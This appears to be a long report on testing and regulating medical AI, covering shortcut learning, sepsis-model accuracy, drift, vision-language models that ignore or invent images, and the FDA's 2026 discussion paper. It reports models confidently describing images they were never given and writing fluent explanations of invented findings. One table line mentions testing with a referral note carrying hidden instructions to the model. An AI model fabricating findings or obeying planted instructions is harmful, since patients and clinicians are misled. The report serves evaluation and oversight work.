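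Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The first figure was high mainly because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). A program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

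To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score at those hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop in performance is uncertain.

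In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is unrelated to the disease it is meant to detect.

In an extreme case from the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published COVID-19 detectors that seemed accurate but had been trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the detectors could use any difference between the sources to tell them apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. It relied partly on the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. When the researchers swapped these letters between one positive and one negative image, the network's predicted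 odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds.

Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks trained on positive and negative X-rays from a single region of Spain. Testing at a new hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. For example, a network can recognize a patient's sex at any hospital, so if the disease is more common in men everywhere, the network can score well by using sex to predict the disease.

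Both failures occurred in research models, not cleared products. Someone who knew where the training images came from could have foreseen them, but a buyer seldom knows that. General models can pick up similar shortcuts, as shown by the pathology backbones that encode which hospital a slide came from.

### The Epic sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sells a narrow model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021.

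Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but researchers measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In the same study, according to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients, only 12% of the alerts were correct, and the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Per 1,000 hospital stays, there would be about 180 alerts, of which about 22 would be correct, and about 44 missed cases.

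Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined the task. It identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model could get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and counted only scores from before a clinician stepped in. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

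Later tests of the same model elsewhere found AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that variation is related to the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could now use these findings to guess how well the model would work there, but the first buyers did not have them.

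Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and lets each hospital tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
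| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which the model catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are correct at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of cases in which patients developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

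*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues that a model's accuracy depends on the institution that uses it. The sepsis results support this. Each hospital could learn how often the model would fail only by testing it on its own patients.

### Drift

Even a good local test can go out of date because of drift, a decline in a model's performance over time caused by changes in the patients, the equipment or the way doctors work.

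The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, uses a risk score to find patients who are likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tracked the score's accuracy from 2016 to 2021, with more than five million veterans in each year. Among patients the score placed in the riskiest tenth, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. By 2021, the score was wrongly flagging an extra 18,288 people.

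The model's performance hardly changed before the COVID-19 pandemic. Then hospital stays fell and more patients saw doctors remotely, which changed many of the model's inputs. The events it predicts also became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, this drop alone would have lowered the share of flags that were correct to about 15%, which accounts for most of the actual decline. Anyone who knew that hospitalizations would fall could have predicted most of this decline, but nobody could have known that in 2018.

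New equipment can cause sudden failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging tools that it built and uses. One tool, which outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain, began to fail more and more often in 2024, but each failure looked like a separate problem. At the annual review, the team found that many of the failed scans came from a new type of CT scanner. The cause was very large images and very thin slices, which this scanner often produces. The clinic no longer runs the tool on such scans while it builds a new model.

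In the Mayo case, staff noticed the failure because the tool returned nothing. A tool that returns a plausible wrong answer can go on failing for much longer before anyone notices. Not every change does harm. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that some breast cancer models still performed well after the software on an ultrasound machine changed, while others did not.

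### Answering without the image

A general model that reads a question along with an image can also fail by answering from the words and ignoring the image. An image-only classifier can take shortcuts too, but only ones that rely on something in the image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training can reward a model for ignoring the image. People mostly ask about things the image shows, so a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. A model that ignores the image can therefore do almost as well in training as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish the two models. In the study's tests, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image.

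In June 2026, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the X-ray by changing it and keeping the question fixed. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a finding was present. Then they altered the images in several ways:

- They swapped the X-ray for another patient's, with either the same correct answer or the opposite one.
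- They blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, or an area of the same size elsewhere.
- They removed the X-ray, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

Five of the eight systems take both images and text. Two are language models that received only the question. The last is a set of narrow classifiers, one for each finding, built on a general image backbone called RAD-DINO. A perfect system would change its answer every time the correct answer changed, and at no other time.

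| System | Accuracy on the original questions | Correct answers that changed when the new X-ray had the opposite answer | Correct answers that changed when the new X-ray had the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers (no text) | 72.2%, on finding questions only | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
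| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when it shouldn't have as when it should have. MedGemma-27B-text beat both without any image as input. On a group of questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answers "yes".

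LLaVA-Med's failures are predictable in one sense, since it is wrong every time a finding is absent. But a buyer who saw only its score on questions where the finding is present would have thought it excellent.

Two radiologists read 200 of the X-rays, half of which showed the finding. One was right on 86% and the other on 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. Blacking out the marked area gave less clear results. One radiologist changed 38% of their correct answers about findings that were present, and the other changed 13%. The three language models that used the image fell between them. A correct answer that stays the same after the blackout is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the image, because other parts of an X-ray can also point to a disease, and the swaps are a better test.

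All these systems are open models, and most are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but larger models have a related fault. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about images that the researchers had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro gave answers that leaned towards disease and included melanoma and heart attacks, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a cancer diagnosis.

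This failure is easy to prevent now that people know about it, because ordinary software can check that an image is attached. It is harder to detect a model that receives the image but hardly uses it. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images, so a high score doesn't show that a model used the images. Newer models may have improved, but a hospital can find out whether they use images only by changing or withholding them, as these researchers did.

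### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025), in *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, showed three older models the chest X-rays of 172 patients with a pneumothorax, three times each. Among the 45 patients over 12 with a small pneumothorax, ChatGPT-4o found it at least once in 44, but all three times in only 19. A doctor who asked only once could not have known whether the model would give the same answer again.

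Consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini 2.0 gave the same answer all three times for each of the 103 patients in the same age group with large pneumothoraces, and those answers were right for 62 patients and wrong for 41. Repeating the question would have made the 41 errors look more trustworthy. Every patient in the study had a pneumothorax, so the study could not measure false alarms.

Developers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next word. A narrow classifier normally gives the same score every time it processes the same file, but it may give a different score for a new image of the same patient. IDx-DR's results hardly varied when operators photographed the same eyes again, but Paige Prostate's sometimes depended on which scanner had imaged the slide.

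Rewording a question can change a language model's answer, a problem that a classifier with no text input doesn't have. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on mammograms with randomness removed. Replacing specialist words such as "mammogram" with plain ones changed 5% to 22% of the answers on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 3% to 38% of the answers about breast density. Shuffling the options and adding a few meaningless ones also changed most of the models' answers.

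Rewording questions can change a system's answers without changing its accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about pathology slides had no measurable effect on the accuracy of four systems, yet it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. About as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A hospital that tested one of these systems would have a good estimate of how often it errs, but the errors would affect different patients depending on how staff worded the question.

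The wording of a question can also affect how software reads the answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues used a shorter question, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing. The software counted all of the few replies as "no" because of sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

A manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the question, the options and their order before testing, and hiding them from the user. A general model set up this way behaves much more like a narrow classifier, but a doctor who types her own questions doesn't have that protection.

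### Whether people can foresee or catch the errors

People usually judge software as they judge other people, expecting that if it can solve a hard problem, it can solve an easy one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested whether this holds for language models by comparing several generations of them on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The newer models were more accurate overall, but they still made mistakes on questions that people considered easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. The newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead, which human checkers frequently accepted.

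Newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions than those older ones did, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to foresee. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists to explain 22 answers, nearly all of them wrong, from Gemma-4-26B and the RAD-DINO classifiers. The radiologists chose the same likely cause for only seven, hardly better than chance. If experts can't agree on why a system went wrong after seeing its answer, they will probably struggle to predict its next error. Some of the answers came from narrow classifiers, so this difficulty isn't confined to language models.

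A model's own confidence is not much help in predicting its failures. In the same study, the systems' average confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98%. Their confidence was also slightly lower for correct answers that depended on the marked part of the X-ray than for those that didn't. Trusting only the most confident answers would therefore have favored those that depended less on the visible evidence.

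Nam and colleagues found that a model's written explanation usually agreed with its answer, so a reader usually could not detect errors by looking for contradictions between the two. On BI-RADS questions about one set of mammograms, the answer and the explanation agreed with each other and were both wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. In less than 5% of cases, the explanation contained the right answer but the final answer was wrong. One model described a breast as normal but chose the category that calls for more imaging. That answer happened to be correct, so the model got full marks.

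A model's explanation can describe things that aren't in the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for real images. The study didn't measure how often doctors would be fooled, but a doctor can't tell from the text alone whether a shadow was invented. She has to check the X-ray herself, so the explanation saves her little time.

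When a narrow tool gives only a flag, the radiologist has no explanation that could mislead her. But she also has little basis for disputing the flag, whereas an explanation that names a location gives her something specific to check.

### Changes made by the vendor

A hospital can also face new errors without changing anything. If its software sends questions to a general model on another company's servers, that company can replace the model, edit its hidden instructions, adjust its safety filters or change how it shrinks large images. The hospital's software stays the same, so staff have no obvious reason to retest it.

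When Tan and colleagues switched their fraud system to a newer Claude model, they measured the result and found that it caught much less fraud. If a vendor made the same switch without telling the bank that used its system, the bank might not find out until chargebacks arrived weeks later. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Asadi and colleagues found that some new versions described images they hadn't been given more often than the versions they replaced.

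Narrow tools also change, as the Siemens bleed detector did. The maker of a cleared device needs FDA authorization for a significant change, but no such rule covers a chatbot that staff use informally.

Even for cleared devices, it can be difficult to connect a patient's injury with a software update. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) notes that records of version changes are incompletely linked to reports of problems after sale. Hospitals can protect themselves against version changes by running an open model on their own computers or by buying access to a fixed version. A fixed version lasts only until the vendor retires it, so a buyer also needs time to test the replacement. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends that laboratories keep a record of every update and a way to restore the previous version.

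### One backbone under many findings

If 14 small classifiers, one for each finding, all use the output of a single backbone, a new scanner that distorts that output can make all 14 worse at once. The same scanner might affect 14 separately trained tools in different ways.

To see what this does to the risk, assume that any model has a 10% chance of degrading in a given year.

| | 14 independent tools | One shared backbone |
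|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings that degrade in a year | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance that at least one degrades | 77% | 10% |
| Chance that five or more degrade | 0.9% | 10% |
| Chance that all 14 degrade | practically zero | 10% |

The hospital with separate tools will probably have a small problem every year, while the one with the shared backbone will have none in most years but a very large one about once a decade.

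Mayo's experience fits the first pattern. A tool that maps nerve fibers in the brain stopped running because someone changed the name of a type of MRI scan. A tool that outlines the prostate stopped after a change to the clinic's computer systems. Neither problem spread to the other tools. Still, separate tools are never completely independent. All of Mayo's tools receive their images through the same routing software, and tools from different companies may have been trained on the same public data or run on the same foundation model.

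There is little evidence that shared backbones fail this way outside the laboratory. There seem to be no published cases of a deployed backbone degrading across all its findings, but these products are so new that there has been little time for such a failure to occur. A developer might also limit the damage by fine-tuning parts of the network separately for each finding.

Supporters of general models reply that one model is easier to monitor than 14. A hospital has one version to track, one company to call, and one set of scanners and settings to check it against. It can also combine the results for all 14 findings, which makes a shared fault much easier to detect. For example, suppose a hospital confirms ten cases of each finding every month, and a shared fault lowers sensitivity from 97% to 87%. For a single tool, the expected number of misses rises from 0.3 to 1.3 a month, which could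 easily be chance. Across all 14 findings, it rises from about 4 to about 18, which someone should notice in the first month.

This reply works well for faults that affect every finding, but not for a fault that affects only one. If the same drop affected only appendicitis, the monthly total would rise from about 4 misses to about 5, and nobody would notice. A single model's performance commonly varies this way between findings. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in X-rays with the opposite answer, the systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. To catch this kind of failure, a hospital still has to count errors for each finding separately, which takes as many confirmed cases as monitoring 14 tools.

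The hospital also needs a plan for when it finds a fault. When Mayo's artery tool failed, specialists outlined the arteries by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Staff can do one tool's work by hand, but a hospital that has to switch off a shared backbone loses all 14 flags at once.

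## How open-ended systems can be validated

A hospital that can't foresee a system's failures can still limit the risk by testing the system on enough cases. The number of cases needed depends on whether testers know which errors to look for.

### The sample-size problem

Suppose a bleed detector finds 190 of 200 bleeds. Its measured sensitivity, p, is 95%, but chance could have moved that figure up or down. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of plausible values:

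[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%, which is narrow enough for a hospital to plan with. Two hundred scans are enough because the detector can miss a bleed only on a scan that has one, and the tester can collect such scans on purpose.

Nobody can collect the right cases for a system that writes reports, because a harmful error could appear in any draft. The system might invent a fracture, confuse left and right, or drop the "no" from "no pneumothorax". If a fraction p of drafts are harmful, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test can't rule out:

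(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no harmful drafts (the "rule of three"). If one harmful draft turns up, the total needed rises to about 47,400 trials.

A safe system can easily fail such a test.

| True rate of harmful drafts | Chance of none in 30,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
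| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

The trials also have to be independent. A developer could produce 30,000 drafts by running 1,000 X-rays 30 times each, but a system that errs once on an X-ray is likely to err on it again. If runs on the same X-ray have a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 drafts are equivalent to 30,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 1,900, independent ones. Finding no errors in them would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 645.

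The result applies only to the kinds of input in the sample. If the test left out a kind of X-ray that makes up 1% of those in real use, and 5% of the drafts on those X-rays are harmful, then at least 1 in 2,000 of all drafts will be harmful, however well the system does on the rest.

Finally, someone has to grade the drafts, which takes 1,000 hours for 30,000 drafts at two minutes each. If graders notice only 80% of harmful drafts, a test that finds none shows only that the rate is below 1 in 8,000, rather than below 1 in 10,000.

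Narrow classifiers also fail rarely, and the same arithmetic applies to those failures. But a bleed detector can make only two kinds of error, missed bleeds and false alarms, and its testers can count both. Developers of open-ended systems can find failures faster by choosing inputs likely to cause them. These stress tests help developers find faults to fix, but they can't show how often the faults will occur in a hospital.

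### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

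FDA guidance on generative AI devices could be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual devices, and it may do the same for generative AI.

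To illustrate the paper's approach, suppose a company wants to sell a system that reads adult chest X-rays and drafts reports for a radiologist to edit and sign.

#### The risk grid

The company would first place the system on a grid that plots how independently the software acts against how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the independence axis. The table shows how different versions of the X-ray system might fit them.

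| Position | Possible version of the X-ray system |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Drafts a description of what the image shows |
| Informational, action-directing | Adds "urgent chest drain advised" |
| Action-taking, supervised | Orders a follow-up CT once the radiologist approves |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Issues the final report without a radiologist |

The second axis can matter as much as the first. In the FDA's example, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both act with the same independence. The X-ray system would rank high on this axis because a missed pneumothorax can kill.

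The FDA would judge what the software does, whatever its label says. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice doesn't make it less directive. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chatbot may start with general information and end by telling a patient what to do. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, just as missing an emergency would.

It is unclear where some systems belong on the grid. The paper treats assigning a diagnosis as taking action, but the X-ray system's draft may name a diagnosis that only the radiologist can finalize. Covington also points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

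#### Ten benchmarking elements

The next step is benchmarking, which means large-scale testing outside patient care. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, and the company would use the ones that suit its device. The right-hand column gives possible tests for the X-ray system.

| Group | Element | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing and escalating emergencies | Check that drafts put a collapsed lung first and don't call harmless findings urgent |
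| Safety | Staying within scope | Submit a knee X-ray, or a referral note with hidden instructions to the model |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Compare words such as "possible" and "definite" with how often the finding is present |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Compare follow-up advice with current guidelines |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Check whether drafts consider more than one explanation for a shadow |
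| Clinical proficiency | Measurement | Compare nodule sizes with a radiologist's measurements |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Ask doctors what they understood from the draft, and whether they trusted it too much |
| Generalizability | Robustness and repeatability | Run the same X-ray ten times |
| Generalizability | Results in subgroups | Compare errors by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and tool use | If the system fetches earlier scans, check what it writes when it fails to find them |

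A company would have to test the finished product as hospitals would use it, and a high score for the foundation model alone would not be enough. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the company would set its methods, scoring rules and pass marks and choose its expert graders in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The paper warns that public test sets may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

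The paper allows a language model to act as a grader if it meets the same standard of independence. Innolitics welcomes this and suggests having people annotate 1,000 of 10,000 reports to train a model that would grade the rest. That could work well for common errors. But if 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 annotated reports contain no harmful ones, in which case they can't show whether the automated grader would detect one. The company could insert errors on purpose, though these might be easier to spot than the system's own.

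Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A device's pass marks should follow from a written specification of what it is supposed to do, and the paper doesn't explain how to write one for software whose outputs vary. For the X-ray system, a company could fairly easily specify a sensitivity for pneumothorax, but it would be much harder to specify what makes the rest of the draft good enough.

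#### Five approaches to clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in a clinic, so the company would also need clinical evidence. The paper lists five approaches, in increasing order of rigor and patient exposure.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the system on stored X-rays and compares the drafts with a reference standard, such as a CT scan from the same day.
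2. In a shadow deployment, the system drafts reports on new X-rays as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees them.
3. Actors play patients with scripted complaints. This suits a chatbot that takes a medical history, and would add little for the X-ray system.
4. Clinicians judge the system's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from. The Seoul comparison of report-drafting models used this method.
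5. In a prospective study, the company follows real use, sometimes by assigning radiologists or patients at random to work with the system or without it.

The paper says that not every device would need a prospective study. The X-ray system should probably have one, because the first four approaches don't show whether radiologists catch its errors. A radiologist who starts from a fluent draft may look less carefully at the image than one who starts from a blank page.

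Shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live cases without its output being used, deserves more attention than it usually gets. A hospital group that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day would produce 30,000 draft reports in a month from its ordinary mix of patients, without using any of the drafts in their care. Grading the drafts would still be slow, but the group could start with those that disagree with the radiologist's own report. Ant International also used shadow deployment to test its fraud model before letting it block payments.

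For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It asks the public how large such studies should be. Lenz considers the five approaches reasonable and says the main difficulty is sample size.

#### Master files for foundation models

The FDA proposes a voluntary master file for devices that run on another company's foundation model. The model's developer would use the file to give the agency confidential details of the model's design, training data and known failures in healthcare, along with plans for announcing updates. Device companies could then refer to the file with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents.

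Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares a master file for a language model to one for a drug capsule. A capsule maker may want to keep its recipe secret from drug companies, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that uses the capsule. The FDA can predict much of a capsule's behavior from its recipe, but it can't tell from a model's design and training data how often the model will invent a finding. A master file wouldn't authorize the model for any use, and the device company would still have to test its own product.

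The promise to announce updates would be the most useful part, since an unannounced change can invalidate every earlier test. But the paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Medical devices are a small market for the largest AI companies.

#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterward

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The company might also update the device under a change control plan if the new version passed the same benchmarks as the old one.

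Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. In its view, a premarket study tests one version of a device on one set of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the device and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics advises companies that would save money under this policy, but it is right that only real use gives a full sample of real inputs.

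Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose hospitals use a system to draft reports on a million X-rays a year, and 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful drafts a year. If clinicians review a random 1% of all drafts, they will see one of those 100 on average, and they have a 37% chance of seeing none.

If an update made harmful drafts ten times as common, about 83 would reach radiologists in the first month, and there would be a 43% chance that none was in that month's sample. Rerunning a fixed set of tests every night, as Innolitics proposes, would catch many such changes sooner, but only if the set includes the kind of case that got worse. The company could also log every correction that radiologists make, which would cover all the drafts but not reveal errors the radiologists overlook.

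The FDA has made a similar offer before. Lenz notes that earlier guidance let companies settle some questions about effectiveness after a device went on sale, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. This arrangement makes more sense for an X-ray system that sends every draft to a radiologist than for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because a patient is less able to notice a mistake.

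### What the public told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The main disputes are about what to test and who is responsible for the results.

#### Device makers and the Chamber of Commerce

Before the paper appeared, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed had taken the general view that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative devices, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

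The most detailed business response to the new paper is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, foundation model developers and health systems. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that similar products from different companies are placed similarly on the grid. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

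The Chamber doesn't want the FDA to treat a device as riskier just because patients use it. It is fair to distinguish software that gives a patient something to discuss at her next appointment from software that tells her to change her medication today, but a conversation can move from the first to the second in a few messages.

It wants the FDA to test particular tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognizing when to escalate, instead of "competency", and to report where the device is and isn't reliable. Radiologists asked for much the same in 2025, so businesses and doctors agree on a good deal about testing.

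#### Doctors, hospitals and radiologists

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the companies that make them are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

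The providers' argument is convincing for errors that come from the model itself, which a small hospital cannot investigate, but less convincing for errors that depend on the hospital. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at hospitals in Michigan and Atlanta, and only the hospitals had the records that showed this. A developer could check for such errors under contract, but it would need access to patient data and the hospital's help in confirming diagnoses.

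The American College of Radiology puts more weight on how hospitals use a device. Targeted News Service summarizes the college's October 19 letter as a call for clinical monitoring and risk controls that fit the context. In the earlier debate, the college had disagreed with AdvaMed, saying that the FDA needed to update its routes to market for generative AI.

#### Patients

Patients also sent comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). David Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and autism advocate writing on his own blog and not for a patient group, raised an objection from outside industry and medicine. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* (2026), he complains that the FDA's paper never mentions neurodivergent users. A chatbot that judges urgency from how people describe their symptoms might well misjudge someone who describes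 pain in an unusual way. The FDA could address this by adding neurodivergent users to the subgroups it already lists, which include people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy.

### Licensing a model like a doctor

The FDA reasons that it could assess software with open-ended inputs much as medical boards assess doctors. The boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, require her to work under supervision, and then trust her with cases they haven't tested her on.

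Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues have proposed a path for clinical AI that resembles physician licensing, according to Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). By contrast, a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) called for model legislation to stop state medical boards from licensing AI "providers". The policies the AMA adopted at its annual meeting describe AI as an assistive tool that should remain under physicians' oversight.

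In some ways, a model is easier to test than a doctor. Evaluators can test it on 30,000 cases, repeat the test after every update, and run it in shadow mode for months without fatigue affecting its output. Every copy of a fixed version is the same, so one test covers them all.

The comparison between models and doctors is weakest on examination scores, because a pass is weaker evidence of a model's ability on untested cases than of a doctor's. Boards can rely on a sample of questions because people's abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can diagnose a rare lung disease from an X-ray can almost certainly tell whether she has been given an X-ray at all. This pattern does not hold for models. Several leading ones described images that nobody had sent them, and GPT-5.1 did not do significantly better on Japan's radiology examination with the images than without them.

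A model also differs from a radiologist in scale. A radiologist who reads 15,000 X-rays a year and makes a harmful error on 1 in 10,000 will make one or two such errors a year, and her colleagues will make different ones. A model with the same error rate that drafts five million reports will make 500, and many of them may be the same mistake.

A doctor can also lose her license or be sued by a patient, but a model can't be held accountable, so someone else has to be. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how the FDA's comparison with an average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm. If the software performs as well as a median clinician but injures a patient through an error no clinician would make, the comparison doesn't settle whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor who relied on it should pay.

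Hospital privileges may be a better model than a license. A license allows a doctor to practice medicine in general, but a hospital decides which procedures she may perform there, based on her training and record in each. Similarly, a hospital could permit the X-ray system to draft reports on its adult frontal X-rays and decide separately whether to allow this for children. This approach would also suit the Chamber's and the radiologists' preference for testing individual tasks.

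### Software that needs no clearance

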